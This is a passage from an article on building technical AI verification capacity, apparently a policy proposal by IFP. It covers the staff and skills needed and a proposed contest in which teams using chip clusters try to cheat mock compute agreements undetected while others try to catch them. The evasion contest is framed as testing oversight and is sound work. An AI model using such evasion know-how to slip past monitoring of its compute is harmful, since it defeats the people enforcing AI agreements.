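| Organizational | Get chip makers to adopt the security designs; fund research; run pilot programs; pay experts to attack the results |

Money alone would speed up much of the hardware work, because some of the devices resemble existing products. The computer science problems are less predictable, and many require people with an unusual combination of skills, who understand both AI and how chips execute code at a low level. Baker and colleagues consider experience in computer security research especially useful.

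Several other tasks need little or no new research, including counting chip-hours, adding up the operations in a declared model and storing sensitive data. A new body could hire for these now and write the procedures while the work is under way.

IFP says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification. The staffing table alone includes 20 chip and equipment specialists, and the equipment they would vet still has to be invented. Cankaya calls for recruits from fields such as silicon photonics, cryptography and data-center networking, as well as engineers who build hardware for high-speed stock trading and independent hackers who like to break things.

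IFP proposes a consortium of government and industry to coordinate this work, because no organization has the job of making sure the technology is ready. One of its projects would be a contest between teams from national AI institutes and companies. Each team would get a cluster of less than one megawatt, or at most about 700 chips of the kind at the example site, and sign mock agreements about how to use it. Prizes would go to teams that cheated without being caught and to teams that proved another team had cheated. The chips would cost up to $21 million per team, but a verification body could use the results to decide whom to hire.
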